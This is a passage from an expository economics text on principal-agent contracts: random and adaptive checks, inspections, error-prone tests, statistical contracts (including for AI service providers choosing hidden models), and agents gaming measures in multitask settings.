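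If a check costs 30, for instance, the best rate is about 71%. The principal promises to pay 21.2 unless the work fails a check, and its total cost is 37.9 instead of 40.5. Random checking also keeps effort worthwhile for the principal at higher checking costs, up to about 46 instead of 37.5. Even at 46, the best rate is 57%, so a principal using this contract should never check only half the jobs. When checks are expensive enough to justify such a low rate, it does better to give up on effort.

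The first contract has no best checking rate, because its total cost, 10.5 + kq, keeps falling as checks become rarer. With k = 30, checking one job in a hundred and paying 1,500 for a pass costs 10.8, while checking one in ten thousand and paying 150,000 costs 10.503. The principal can always save a little more by checking less often and raising the prize, but cannot stop checking altogether, because the agent would then have no reason to work. Saig and colleagues prove that this lack of a best rate is general when the principal can commit to random checks and promise prizes of any size.

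A limit on the prize would stop the principal from making checks ever rarer and prizes ever larger. If it can pay at most 100, it has to check at least 15% of jobs. The agent must also trust the principal to check as often as it promised. Strausz notes that agents and courts may find it hard to verify that a principal followed its promised random policy. A principal who owes 150,000 only if it checks has a motive to skip the check.

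Risk aversion works against rare prizes too. With the square-root agent, the best contract treats an unchecked job as no evidence either way and pays 30.25 for it, what the agent would get if effort were contractible. It pays more after a pass and less after a fail. Rarer checks require a wider gap between the two, and the risk premium, 5.25 when the principal checks every job, becomes 5.25/q. The total is then

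30.25 + 5.25/q + kq

and the best rate is √(5.25/k) for checking costs between 5.25 and about 13. (Above 13, pay after a fail would reach its floor of zero.) If a check costs 10, the principal checks 72% of jobs and pays about 57 after a pass and 0.45 after a fail.

In Dye's model, the principal does not need to choose at random which jobs to check. When many outputs are possible, the principal can set the critical level so that any desired proportion of jobs falls below it.

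Saig and colleagues offer two other ways to restore a best contract. One is to assume that the principal cannot commit to how often it checks. The other is to require that the agent never receive more after a check than without one. They think this requirement fits jobs where a closer look mostly reveals faults, such as security holes in computer code. In the example, the contract that pays unless a check fails is the cheapest one that meets the requirement, because a checked pass has to pay at least 15/q and an unchecked job has to pay at least as much as a checked pass.

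The gain from random checks may be modest once such a restriction applies. In one of their numerical examples, the principal gets one signal free and can buy a second for 1. If the principal always buys the second signal after a favourable first one, pay and checking cost 6.6 in total. Buying it only 62.5% of the time after a favourable first signal, and never paying the agent more because of it, lowers the total to 6.375.

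### Buying evidence until it is clear enough

A principal may also be able to decide how much evidence to buy as it comes in. In Georgiadis and Szentes' model, the agent chooses effort once. The principal then watches a noisy record whose average growth rate equals the agent's effort, and pays a constant amount per unit of time to keep watching. The principal's running score is the record so far minus what the intended effort would have produced on average. If the agent made that effort, the score is as likely to rise as to fall.

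Under certain conditions, the best policy sets two limits on the score, one above zero and one below. The principal stops checking when the score reaches either one. The agent receives a bonus at the upper limit and only the base wage at the lower one.

Suppose the limits are 4 and −1. If the agent works, the score has a 20% chance of reaching the upper limit before the lower one, and the evaluation lasts 4 units of time on average. If shirking slows the record's growth by half a unit per unit of time, the chance of a bonus falls to about 1.2%.

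Two limits are enough because the principal, by choosing when to stop, can produce any distribution of final scores that averages zero, at an average cost equal to the distribution's variance. If we put a value on incentives, as we did with μ in the pay condition, the net cost of each final score is the agent's pay plus the cost of the evidence, minus the value of the incentive.

The principal wants the mix of scores that averages zero and has the lowest average net cost. On a graph of net cost against score, a mix of two scores lies on the straight line between their points, and no mix of three or more that averages zero has a lower average net cost than the best such mix of two. The remaining step is to find a price at which the chosen mix gives the agent exactly the right incentive.

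Georgiadis and Szentes prove that if the agent has constant absolute risk aversion, such a price exists and the best contract has a single bonus. The same holds for constant relative risk aversion with a coefficient above one half, which includes logarithmic utility. For other utility functions, if their method yields a best contract, there is one with at most three levels of pay. The results also require the first-order approach to be valid, and Georgiadis and Szentes show that it is when the marginal cost of effort rises steeply enough.

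Below one half, as noted in the section on threshold payments, a rare and very large bonus comes arbitrarily close to the first best. A rough calculation shows where the one half comes from. If the lower limit is −ε, very close to zero, and the upper limit is a large value s, the chance of a bonus is about ε/s and the average cost of evidence is about εs.

The incentive is roughly ε times the utility of the bonus. If the bonus is w and the coefficient of relative risk aversion is γ, utility grows like w^(1−γ), so ε can shrink like 1/w^(1−γ). The two costs then behave like this:

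cost of evidence ∝ s/w^(1−γ)

average bonus payment ∝ w^γ/s

Both vanish as w grows if s grows faster than w^γ but more slowly than w^(1−γ). This is possible only if γ is less than one half.

In Georgiadis and Szentes' simulations, an agent whose coefficient is just above one half gets a large but rare bonus, while one whose coefficient is close to 1 gets a small, frequent one. When evidence costs more, the principal moves the limits closer together and pays a larger bonus more often. The principal pays a single bonus only because it can stop watching early. If it had to decide in advance how long to watch, it would pay a different amount for nearly every score.

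They also consider a principal who first sees a free signal, such as a firm's accounts. If a best contract exists, the principal buys more evidence only when the signal falls in a middle range, and otherwise bases pay on the signal alone. In Dye's model, the principal also investigates the worst results. The wage floor probably explains much of the difference, because after a very bad signal the agent's pay is already at or near the floor and more bad news could not lower it further.

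In some jobs, the evidence already exists, such as thousands of recorded customer calls, but analyzing it is expensive. Li and Yang (2018), in *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, study a principal who pays to sort such data into grades, and pays more for finer grades. With one agent and two levels of effort, each grade in the best scheme covers a range of the likelihood ratio, and pay rises with the strength of the evidence for effort.

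They give an example with square-root utility in which the bracket from the pay condition is spread evenly between −1/2 and 1/2. The best pass-or-fail grading passes the top third of cases, and average pay is then 12.5% higher than it would be with infinitely fine grading. With three grades, it is only about 4% higher. Even a moderate cost of grading can therefore justify using very few grades.

### Adaptive checks on AI services

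Saig and colleagues apply the two-stage check to a company that buys text or code from an AI provider. The buyer cannot see which AI model produced the output, so the provider can save money by using a cheaper one. The provider's choice of model is the hidden effort. The buyer starts with a crude evaluation, which is free in the basic version of the analysis, and can pay for a better one depending on the result.

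Finding the best such contract, or even one that gets the buyer within a fixed factor of the best payoff, is NP-hard in general, which means that computer scientists do not expect a fast method to exist. The proof turns a network into a contract problem. Each first result corresponds to a point, and each bad choice by the provider corresponds to a link between two points. A second look at a point exposes a bad choice on any link that touches it. To deter every bad choice at the lowest cost, the buyer has to find the smallest set of points that touches all the links, which is also an NP-hard problem.

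The difficulty disappears if the provider has only a few models to choose from or if only a few results are possible. It also disappears if the buyer wants the most expensive model, the two evaluations are independent given the model, and the monotone likelihood ratio property holds. In that case, the best contract needs to pay after only one combination of first and second results.

For question answering, Saig and colleagues used data on 805 prompts and three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o. A free check tested whether the answer had at least 250 characters. For about $0.30, a human could compare the answer with one from GPT-4. Saig and colleagues assumed that a better answer was worth $2 to the buyer. The best contract pays $0.03 for a long answer without further checks. It sends short answers to the human and pays $0.47 for those that win the comparison.

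This gives the buyer about $1.00 per question, 14% more than the best contract that treats all answers alike. The contract induces the provider to use GPT-4o, which would not be worthwhile for the buyer without the adaptive second look. Only about 11% of GPT-4o's answers are short, so the buyer spends about 3 cents per question on human judges. The provider receives about 5 cents for an answer that costs it half a cent, so most of its pay is rent.

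The size of the gain is uncertain. When Saig and colleagues resampled the prompts, the adaptive contract was strictly better about 90% of the time, with gains of 1.5% to 21% in those cases. The gain also depends on the assumed value of a good answer and the assumed cost of a human comparison. The option to choose when to check is worth most at intermediate costs, because the buyer should always check if checking is very cheap and never check if it is very expensive.

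The coding case uses success rates from SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The buyer tests the provider's work on two bugs and can then test it on eight more. When further testing is cheap, the buyer should continue only if the code passes both initial tests. When it is more expensive, the buyer should continue only if the code fails both. If it costs more still, the buyer should stop after the first two tests.

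The switch to inspecting failures resembles Dye's policy, but the reason seems to be different. GPT-5, the model the buyer wants, fixes 65% of bugs, and its closest cheap rival, GPT-5 mini, fixes 59.8%. The provider is risk-neutral and cannot be fined, so average pay is proportional to L/(L − 1), as in the section on threshold payments. Here L is the likelihood ratio of the result that the buyer pays for:

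| What the buyer pays for | Likelihood ratio, GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini | Average pay, as a multiple of the difference in cost | How often GPT-5 triggers more tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes both initial tests and all eight others | 2.30 | 1.8 | 42% |
| Fails both initial tests, then passes all eight others | 1.48 | 3.1 | 12% |
| Passes both initial tests, with no further testing | 1.18 | 6.5 | 0% |

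A perfect record is the strongest evidence of effort, so rewarding it costs the buyer least when testing is cheap. A double failure is weaker evidence but happens less often, so it triggers fewer expensive tests. Dye's principal investigates bad results to protect a risk-averse agent from bad luck, whereas the buyer here investigates them because they are rare, and pays a large prize if the code then does very well. It's hard to imagine a company signing such a contract, and a provider who could tell which tests came first would have a reason to fail them deliberately.

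### Inspecting effort instead of output

A principal might prefer to spend the money on finding out what the agent did. *Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024) studies a principal who sees for free whether a job succeeds and can pay to inspect the agent's choice of action. An agent who took the agreed action gets the promised reward if the job succeeds, while one caught by an inspection taking a different action gets nothing.

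In this setup, the principal cannot pay extra because an inspection took place. Otherwise, checks would again become extremely rare, because the principal could inspect one time in a million, pay a million times the cost of effort when it did, and get almost the whole surplus.

In their main example, a success is worth 1. The agent can do nothing and succeed one time in ten, spend 0.1 and succeed half the time, or spend 0.35 and always succeed. Inspecting whether the agent took the best action costs the principal 0.1. Without inspections, the principal has to pay 0.5 for a success and keeps 0.5. If it always inspects, it can pay 0.35 and keep 0.55 after inspection costs.

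Random inspection does better still. If the principal inspects one time in three and pays 0.375, the agent does no better by doing nothing than by working, and the principal keeps about 0.59. Ezra and colleagues give an example with a higher figure, 17/28 or about 0.61, in which the principal inspects with probability 3/7 and pays 0.35. But on those terms the agent would break even by working and could expect 0.02 by doing nothing, since an idle agent sometimes succeeds and escapes inspection.

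Applying the same idea to the running example shows how the value of inspecting effort depends on what else the principal can see. Suppose checking output is free, and the principal pays for an output of 80 unless an inspection, made with probability q, finds that the agent shirked. Average pay is then 6.3/(0.6 + 0.1q), which falls from 10.5 with no inspections to 9 when the principal always inspects. Inspection can therefore save at most the rent of 1.5. Always inspecting is best if each inspection costs less than about 1.29, inspecting at random is best if it costs between 1.29 and 1.75, and never inspecting is best if it costs more.

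If no information is free, inspecting effort becomes much more valuable. The principal can offer a payment of 9/q that the agent loses only if an inspection reveals shirking, so an agent who works bears no risk. With k = 30, the best inspection rate is about 55% and the total cost is about 32.9, compared with 37.9 for random checks of output at the same price. But effort is often harder to inspect than output, so a fair comparison should account for the difference in price.

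### What happens when audits become more or less likely

*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) tested how workers respond to the chance of a check in a field experiment with telephone fundraisers. The fundraisers' pay depended on the pledges they reported, which gave them a reason to invent some. Their employer could call the supposed donors back. It told the call centres about a larger share of the false pledges it found at some times than at others, so that the strictness of auditing seemed to vary.

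Many of the fundraisers cheated more when auditing seemed lax, as the theory predicts. But many others did not, and the difference was related to how workers felt the employer treated them. A principal who employs both kinds of worker may need fewer checks than the model implies, though the workers who respond to auditing must still expect some.

Olken (2007), *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the largest change in the chance of an audit, in an experiment with road projects in more than 600 Indonesian villages. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects, but Olken arranged for randomly chosen villages to learn in advance that an audit was certain. He measured the missing money by comparing what each village said it had spent with independent engineers' estimates of what the road had cost to build.

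Making audits certain reduced the missing share of spending by about 8 percentage points, while encouraging villagers to take part in monitoring had little effect on average. In the simple models above, a twenty-five-fold increase in the chance of a check would let the principal cut the stakes by the same factor, or would make a weak incentive very strong. The actual reduction was significant, but much of the loss remained, perhaps because an audit does not always expose theft or lead to punishment. Olken compared only two audit rates, so the study does not show whether auditing half the projects would have achieved most of the reduction at half the cost, or very little of it.

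## Errors in the check and how strict it should be

Effort is more expensive to induce when the check is sometimes wrong, because good work can fail and bad work can pass. Which of these errors the principal should try harder to avoid depends on whether hidden effort means it has to pay the agent mainly a rent or mainly compensation for risk.

### How errors dilute incentives

Call a job in the running example good if it is worth 80 and bad otherwise, and let the check report only a pass or a fail. Write FP for the chance that bad output passes and FF for the chance that good output fails. If output is good with probability g, the job passes with probability

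g(1 − FF) + (1 − g)FP = FP + g(1 − FP − FF)

Effort raises g from g_shirk to g_work, so it raises the chance of passing by

p_work − p_shirk = (g_work − g_shirk)(1 − FP − FF)

The errors therefore multiply the gap in pass rates between working and shirking by 1 − FP − FF. If both error rates are 10%, a working agent passes 66% of the time instead of 70%, and a shirking agent 18% instead of 10%, so the gap falls from 0.6 to 0.48. The risk-neutral agent then needs a bonus of 9/0.48 = 18.75 instead of 15, and average pay rises from 10.5 to 12.375.

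Even an inaccurate check can be worth using. With both error rates at 40%, the bonus has to be 75 and average pay is 40.5, which is still less than the 48 that effort adds. The principal stops paying for effort when both rates reach about 42%. At 50%, the result of the check doesn't depend on the quality of the output, so no bonus can induce effort.

This section has covered only accidental errors in the check. The next section takes up a different problem, an agent who can make bad work look good.

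### Demanding more than one pass

The bonus depends on the sum of the two error rates, but average pay does not. As the section on threshold payments shows, average pay is c × L/(L − 1), where L is the likelihood ratio of the result that earns the bonus. Here that result is a pass, so errors affect average pay only through the ratio of the two pass chances, p_work/p_shirk. Suppose the check never passes bad output but fails half of all good output. Working and shirking agents both pass half as often as they would under a perfect check, so the ratio stays at 7. The principal doubles the bonus to 30, pays it half as often, and still spends 10.5 on average. If the check instead passes 10% of bad output and never fails good output, average pay rises to 12.17.

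This gives the principal a reason to trade one error for the other. Suppose it can repeat the check, with independent errors each time. (The last column is for the risk-averse agent of the second section.)

| Rule for passing | False passes | False fails | Bonus, risk-neutral agent | Average pay, risk-neutral agent | Average pay, risk-averse agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 10% | 18.75 | 12.38 | 39.02 |
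| At least one of two | 19% | 1% | 18.75 | 14.06 | 37.57 |
| Both of two | 1% | 19% | 18.75 | 10.69 | 39.82 |
| At least two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 15.89 | 10.94 | 36.26 |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% | 20.60 | 10.52 | 42.04 |

Requiring two passes leaves the sum of the error rates at 20%, so the bonus stays at 18.75. But a shirking agent now passes only 9% of the time, and average pay drops to about 10.69. Only jobs that pass the first check need the second. Average pay doesn't drop if the second check repeats the first one's mistakes. No number of checks can bring it below 10.5, because a shirking agent sometimes produces good work by luck.

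With a risk-neutral agent under limited liability, then, false passes cost the principal more than false failures when the check decides payment, but not when it decides whether to use the work. If the principal threw away every job that failed, requiring a second pass would make it discard another 9% of the good jobs. It would lose about 5 per job to save 1.7 in pay. It should therefore set a stricter standard for paying the bonus than for accepting the output.

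### When false fails cost more

The last column of the table, for the risk-averse agent, reverses the ranking of the first three rules. Passing either of two checks is the cheapest of the three and passing both is the most expensive. This agent gets no rent, only the risk premium described in the second section, which depends on the gap between working and shirking and on how often an agent who works fails. The gap is the same under all three rules, so only the failure rate differs. It is 25% when passing either check is enough, 34% under the remaining rule and 43% when the agent must pass both.

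Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Monitoring with Rich Data*, show that this concern outweighs all others when there is plenty of evidence. In their model, a risk-averse agent chooses one of a limited number of actions, and the principal then sees n independent signals of that choice. The cost of inducing effort approaches the first best as n grows, and they study how quickly it can do so.

Suppose the agent produces a batch of ten pieces and chooses effort once, for the whole batch, at the same cost as before. Each piece is good with probability 0.7 with effort and 0.1 without, and the check makes no errors. The agent passes by producing enough good pieces. The last three columns show how far average pay exceeds what the principal would pay if effort were contractible:

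| Good pieces needed | Working agent fails | Shirking agent passes | Risk-neutral agent | Risk-averse agent | Risk-averse agent, refusal worth zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | 26% | 3.23 | 0.002 | 7.61 |
| 4 | 1.1% | 1.3% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 7 | 35% | 0.001% | 0.0001 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| 10 | 97% | almost never | almost zero | 310 | 310 |

When the agent is risk-neutral, the only loss is the rent, and a stricter bar always reduces it. At the strictest bar, the principal pays only for a perfect batch, with a bonus of about 319 that an agent who works earns 3% of the time.

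With the risk-averse agent, the best threshold is two good pieces, just above the average of one that a shirking agent produces. A shirking agent then passes about a quarter of the time, so the principal has to widen the pay gap between a pass and a fail. The wider gap costs the principal very little, because an agent who works fails only about once in 7,000 batches.

The agent in the last column is also risk-averse but gets zero from refusing the contract, so the principal cannot lower pay after a failure enough to remove the rent. Both errors now matter, and a bar of four is best. Frick and colleagues find more generally that when limited liability is this severe, the bar should be set where the evidence is equally likely with and without effort, which here is between three and four good pieces. The advice to be strict therefore addresses the problem of rent, while the advice to be lenient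 addresses risk.

Under the lenient bar, most shirking agents fail, and failing cuts the risk-averse agent's pay from about 30 to 2, which is unpleasant but not ruinous. The bar therefore works differently from Mirrlees's scheme of rare, severe penalties, though the two may look similar.

### Why two pay levels are enough

Under the best contract, the excess cost shrinks roughly like e^(−Kn), where

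K = Σ f_shirk × ln(f_shirk/f_work)

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much a shirking agent's results differ from a working agent's. K is about 0.79 for the batch, so once the batch is large, each extra piece cuts the excess cost by about 55%. Frick and colleagues prove that a contract with two pay levels and the most lenient bar that still induces effort achieves the same K as the best contract of any kind.

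Linear pay does much worse. If each good piece adds the same amount to the risk-averse agent's utility, the excess cost is 5.25/n, or 0.525 for the batch of ten, compared with 0.002 under the lenient bar. Matching that 0.002 with linear pay would take a batch of about 2,200 pieces. Linear pay does worse because it varies even between results that don't suggest shirking, where the variation is useless. An agent who works will often produce six good pieces or eight, for example, and bears the risk of being paid differently for them.

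Firms may already set a lenient bar. Frick and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Joseph and Kalwani, who observed that organisations tend to use bonuses to reward acceptable rather than exceptional performance. Firms could have many other reasons for doing this, however.

The result holds only if the agent's alternatives are clearly different from the intended effort. Suppose the risk-averse agent can also make half the effort, at half the cost, and produce good pieces with probability 0.4. With a bar of two, this agent still passes 95% of the time, so halving the effort is well worth it. To prevent this, the principal has to raise the bar to four, which increases the excess cost from 0.002 to 0.17.

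When effort can vary continuously, there is always another effort level that a check can barely distinguish from the intended one. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) studies this case for people hired to label data for language models. If the company inspects n labels, the excess cost under two-level pay falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), and two-level pay is no longer as good as the best contract. So the case for a simple pass mark seems strongest where the agent can only do the job or skip it, as with running a test.

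### Contracts as statistical tests

Paying according to a check is much like running a hypothesis test, which uses data to decide between two explanations, in this case that the agent worked or that the agent shirked. The test can go wrong by failing an agent who worked or passing one who shirked. Either error can result from luck as well as from a fault in the check. In the single-job example, where the check has 10% error rates, a working agent fails 34% of the time and a shirking agent passes 18% of the time.

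Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Delegated Classification*, prove that with two levels of effort the correspondence is exact. If the principal wants to keep the largest possible payment as small as it can, it should pay for every result that is at least as likely with effort as without. This is also the test that minimises the sum of the two errors, and the payment is

bonus = c/(1 − sum of errors)

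In the example, this gives 9/(1 − 0.52) = 18.75, as before. For the batch of ten, the rule gives a threshold of four and a bonus of 9.2.

A principal who cares about average pay needs a different test. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) shows that this test should minimise the ratio of the shirking agent's chance of passing to the working agent's. The paper also allows for several ways of shirking and for a principal who knows only an upper limit on the cost of effort. The principal then chooses the test that does best against the kind of shirking that is hardest to detect.

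With a risk-averse agent and two pay levels, the best rule is again a cutoff in the likelihood ratio. Jeong, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics*, prove this for an agent who controls a machine or process that the principal sees only through noisy measurements. One of their examples is a health insurer that infers a patient's physical activity from weekly weighings. If U is the value of refusing, the agent's utility from pay should be

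after a pass: U + c(1 − p_shirk)/(p_work − p_shirk)

after a fail: U − c × p_shirk/(p_work − p_shirk)

With an exact check, these formulas give 7 and 2 units, as in the second section. With 10% error rates, they give about 7.6 and 1.4 units.

### What the tests cost on real data

In *Delegated Classification*, a client such as a hospital pays a firm, the agent, to train a classifier, which is a program that sorts items into categories. The firm can save money by secretly using fewer training examples, and the client checks the classifier's accuracy on a validation set of fresh examples. Saig and colleagues calculated contracts from records of how accuracy improves with training data, mainly for recognising handwritten digits. Larger validation sets reduced the payment the client had to offer. Two training methods that both reached about 94% accuracy with some 23,000 examples required very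 different payments, because the payment depends on how clearly the extra training shows up in the results.

In their 2024 work on text generation, Saig and colleagues studied the AI provider from the previous section, whose choice of model is hidden from the client. They used benchmark results for Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama models and assumed that the client wants the largest version. Of two sets of programming problems, the easier one required the larger bonus because the small models did nearly as well on it as the large model did. Uncertainty about the provider's costs raised payments by about 15% on both sets.

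Their conversation data shows the choice between the two tests. Another model, GPT-4, scored the answers from 1 to 10, and pay could not fall as the score rose. In dollars per million tokens (the units in which models process text), the two contracts were:

| What the client minimises | Average pay | Largest payment | Standard deviation of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pay | 4.19 | 10.6 | 5.2 |
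| Largest payment | 4.73 | 6.16 | 1.71 |

The first contract pays only for the highest-quality answers. It saves the client 11% on average but makes the provider's income about three times as variable, so a risk-averse provider would want compensation.

These are calculations from benchmark scores, not results from actual contracts. But pay by result may become more common in this market. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, report that several AI providers now promote it, and that Amazon's guidance suggests paying a recruiting service for each successful hire.

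### When the client can walk away

Services like these often have no fixed end, which is a problem for strict bars. Over a fixed term, the contract with the lowest average pay rewards only a perfect record. But if the client leaves after the first failure, the record always ends with a failure, so the provider is never paid. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) show in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* that the provider would then use the cheap model from the start.

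Paying for each success can also fail to make the provider use the model that succeeds more often. A client who leaves after the first success pays only once, whichever model the provider used. In the coding data that Velasevic and colleagues use, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 succeeds 61% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%. But Opus costs 3.4 times as much per task, so the provider reaches the first success more cheaply with Sonnet.

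Their solution is to pay a fixed sum if, when the client leaves, the record is at least as likely under the promised model as under the cheap one. This keeps the largest payment as low as possible, but an honest provider can easily lose the payment through bad luck. The client can protect honest providers by refusing payment only when the record is, say, at least 20 times as likely under the cheap model as under the promised one. An honest provider then loses the payment at most 5% of the time, no matter how the client decides when to leave, but the client has to offer a larger sum.

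Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, pay the provider a share of measured accuracy instead of setting a threshold. The provider secretly chooses both the model and how much computation to spend on each task. Once the share passes a certain point, the provider switches from the cheap model to the better one. Related research uses similar tests to screen agents rather than motivate them. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026), for example, the contract deters agents who know they have nothing worth testing.

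### What accuracy is worth

Kim published a ranking in 1995 that sometimes lets a principal tell which of two checks is better without working out a contract for each. It uses the ratio f_shirk/f_work, on which pay depends in the pay condition. For an agent who works, this ratio averages 1 under any check. A useless check always gives exactly 1, and a better check spreads the ratio further to either side of 1.

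Kim showed that one check is better than another, whatever the agent's preferences, if its ratios are a mean-preserving spread of the other's. This means its ratios are distributed like the other's plus noise that averages zero. Jewitt also studied this ranking, which Frick and colleagues describe as an extension of David Blackwell's older ranking for information in general.

For the agent with square-root utility, the spread even gives the cost directly. As long as pay stays above zero, the risk premium is c² divided by the variance of the ratio:

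| Check | Possible ratios | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, with 10% error rates | 0.27 or 2.41 | 8.77 |
| Pass or fail, no errors | 0.14 or 3 | 5.25 |
| Exact value of output | 0.14, 1 or 7 | 2.19 |

Removing the errors is therefore worth about 3.5 per job to this principal, compared with about 1.9 if the agent is risk-neutral. A principal should compare these sums with the cost of the better check, and may well decide to accept the errors.

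Kim's ranking does not rank many pairs of checks, including the following pair from Frick and colleagues. The first check passes 99% of agents who work and 20% of those who shirk. The second passes 80% and 1%. Each check's error rates add up to 21%, so the risk-neutral agent of the running example needs a bonus of 11.4 under either. But that agent's rent falls from 2.28 under the first check to 0.11 under the second, while the risk-averse agent's premium rises from 0.14 to 2.31.

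With enough data, the check with the higher divergence K is the better one in almost every pair when agents are risk-averse, unless limited liability is severe. Here K is about 3.2 for the first check and 1.5 for the second. A principal who can collect many such signals should therefore prefer the first check, which rarely fails an agent who works.

### When a better check weakens effort

If the principal can rewrite the contract, a more accurate check never hurts, because the principal could always add random errors to recreate the less accurate one. Under a fixed payment schedule, a more accurate check can do harm when it measures quality on a scale and the bar is in the wrong place. It does no harm in the pass-or-fail example, because fewer errors always widen the gap between working and shirking.

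Suppose effort raises quality from 50 to 60 at a cost of 9, and the agent gets 40 for a measured quality of at least 65. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 10, an agent who works passes 31% of the time and one who shirks passes 7% of the time. Effort then adds 9.7 to expected pay, slightly more than it costs. If a better instrument reduces the standard deviation to 2, even an agent who works passes less than 1% of the time, so effort adds only 0.25 to expected pay and the agent stops working.

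The old check's errors had been motivating the agent. With the new check, the principal should lower the threshold to 55, where a bonus of about 9.1 is enough to motivate effort.

A principal who overestimates what effort can achieve may set the bar too high. Saig and colleagues simulated clients who had to predict, from a small pilot, how a classifier's accuracy would improve with more training data. Clients who predicted too little improvement lost accuracy roughly in line with the size of their mistake. When clients overestimated the improvement even slightly, the firm's best response was to train on the smallest dataset available.

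## Effort aimed at the check instead of the quality

An agent who knows how a check works can raise the result without raising the value of the output. A teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores might neglect whatever the test leaves out, drill pupils in tricks that raise scores but teach them little, or change pupils' answers. These responses call for different remedies, so economists have mostly modelled them separately.

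The management scholar Steven Kerr described the general problem in 1975 in "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, remarks that the classic model of moral hazard cannot represent this problem, because it assumes that pay can depend on everything the principal cares about.

### Neglecting what the check leaves out

Holmström and Milgrom (1991) add tasks to their linear model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their example, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures with some noise, and higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. The teacher does some of both without incentive pay, but more effort on one makes further effort on the other more burdensome.

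Let B₁ and B₂ be the value of an extra unit of measured and unmeasured effort. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which the marginal cost of each kind of effort rises as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ is the rate at which it rises as the agent does more of the other. If the agent receives a share α of measured output, each extra unit of measured effort displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of unmeasured effort. The best share is

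α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

where r is risk aversion and σ² is the noise in the measure, as before. The numerator is the value of an extra unit of measured effort minus the value of what it displaces.

In the one-task example from the section on linear payments, the best share was 50%. If the agent also has an unmeasured task worth 1 per unit, and each unit of measured effort displaces half a unit of effort on that task, the best share drops to 29%. If the unmeasured task is worth 2 per unit, the share drops to zero. Above 2, the principal would like to charge the agent for good results, but an agent who can freely lower the results would do so, and flat pay is best. A more accurate test would not help, because noise affects only the denominator of the formula for the share. If the tasks instead support each other, so that each unit of measured effort brings half a unit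 of unmeasured effort, the share rises to 86%.

Holmström and Milgrom also prove that flat pay is best for a home contractor under three conditions. First, how hard the contractor finds the work depends only on total hours. Second, the contractor willingly works up to some number of hours without a bonus. Third, the job is worthless if the unmeasured part, such as attention to detail, gets no time. Any bonus for finishing early, however small, then moves every hour to speed and makes the job worthless, because the contractor finds an hour spent on either part equally hard. Under flat pay, the contractor has no reason to prefer either part and divides the hours as the homeowner wishes. Flat pay is best even if the contractor is risk-neutral.

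The sudden jump to total neglect depends on effort being perfectly interchangeable, which seems rare. The argument also assumes the agent will do some work for a flat wage. The agent in the running example won't, so paying a flat wage there means giving up on effort.

Holmström and Milgrom use the result to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward punctuality while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, so a bonus for speed does less harm to it. They acknowledge that the difference may also arise because homeowners often change the design midway, which would void a punctuality clause.

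Sometimes the principal can give the agent ownership of the value that isn't measured. Holmström and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant loses part of its value as a business, but a hired manager doesn't bear that loss, so the chain cannot safely give the manager equally strong incentives to sell.

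*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment in Chinese factories where managers observed how much each worker produced but not how well. The researchers introduced a bonus for quantity and hired inspectors to check quality without the workers' knowledge, collecting more than 2,200 observations on 126 workers. Among workers with flat base pay, quantity rose a lot and quality fell sharply. Among those whose base pay was already a piece rate, quantity rose only a little and quality did not change.

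The piece-rate workers probably favoured quantity already, so the bonus changed their priorities less. Hong and colleagues (2018) describe the contrast more cautiously in the published version. They report that workers traded quality for quantity, but that the effect was statistically significant only under flat base pay, so the quality of the piece-rate workers' output may also have fallen, but by less. They also note that most earlier studies had not found such clear evidence of a trade-off. The managers saw only quantity, so they could easily have judged the bonus a success.

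### Scoring well with work of little value

Until 1992, Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised. Gibbons recounts that mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, and that California officials were preparing to close the repair business statewide. The mechanics were busy enough, but the payment schedule made unnecessary repairs as attractive to them as necessary ones.

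Gibbons gives a simple model of this, drawing on work by George Baker. Suppose an agent can do thorough work, a₁, and superficial work, a₂, at a cost of a₁²/2 + a₂²/2. Each unit of thorough work adds 7 to the output's value and 3 points to its score. Each unit of superficial work adds 1 to the value and 4 points to the score. The agent is risk-neutral and receives b per point.

The agent does more thorough work until the marginal cost, a₁, equals the extra pay, 3b. In the same way, a₂ = 4b. The output is then worth 7 × 3b + 4b = 25b, and the agent's cost is (9b² + 16b²)/2 = 12.5b². The total gain, 25b − 12.5b², is highest at b = 1:

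| Contract | Thorough work | Superficial work | Score | Value of output | Cost of effort | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per point | 3 | 4 | 25 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 per point | 6 | 8 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| First best | 7 | 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

Doubling the pay doubles both the score and the value of the output, but the agent wastes so much effort on superficial work that the whole gain disappears. In general, if f₁ and f₂ are what the two kinds of work add to value and g₁ and g₂ are what they add to the score, the best rate is

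b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂)/(g₁² + g₂²)

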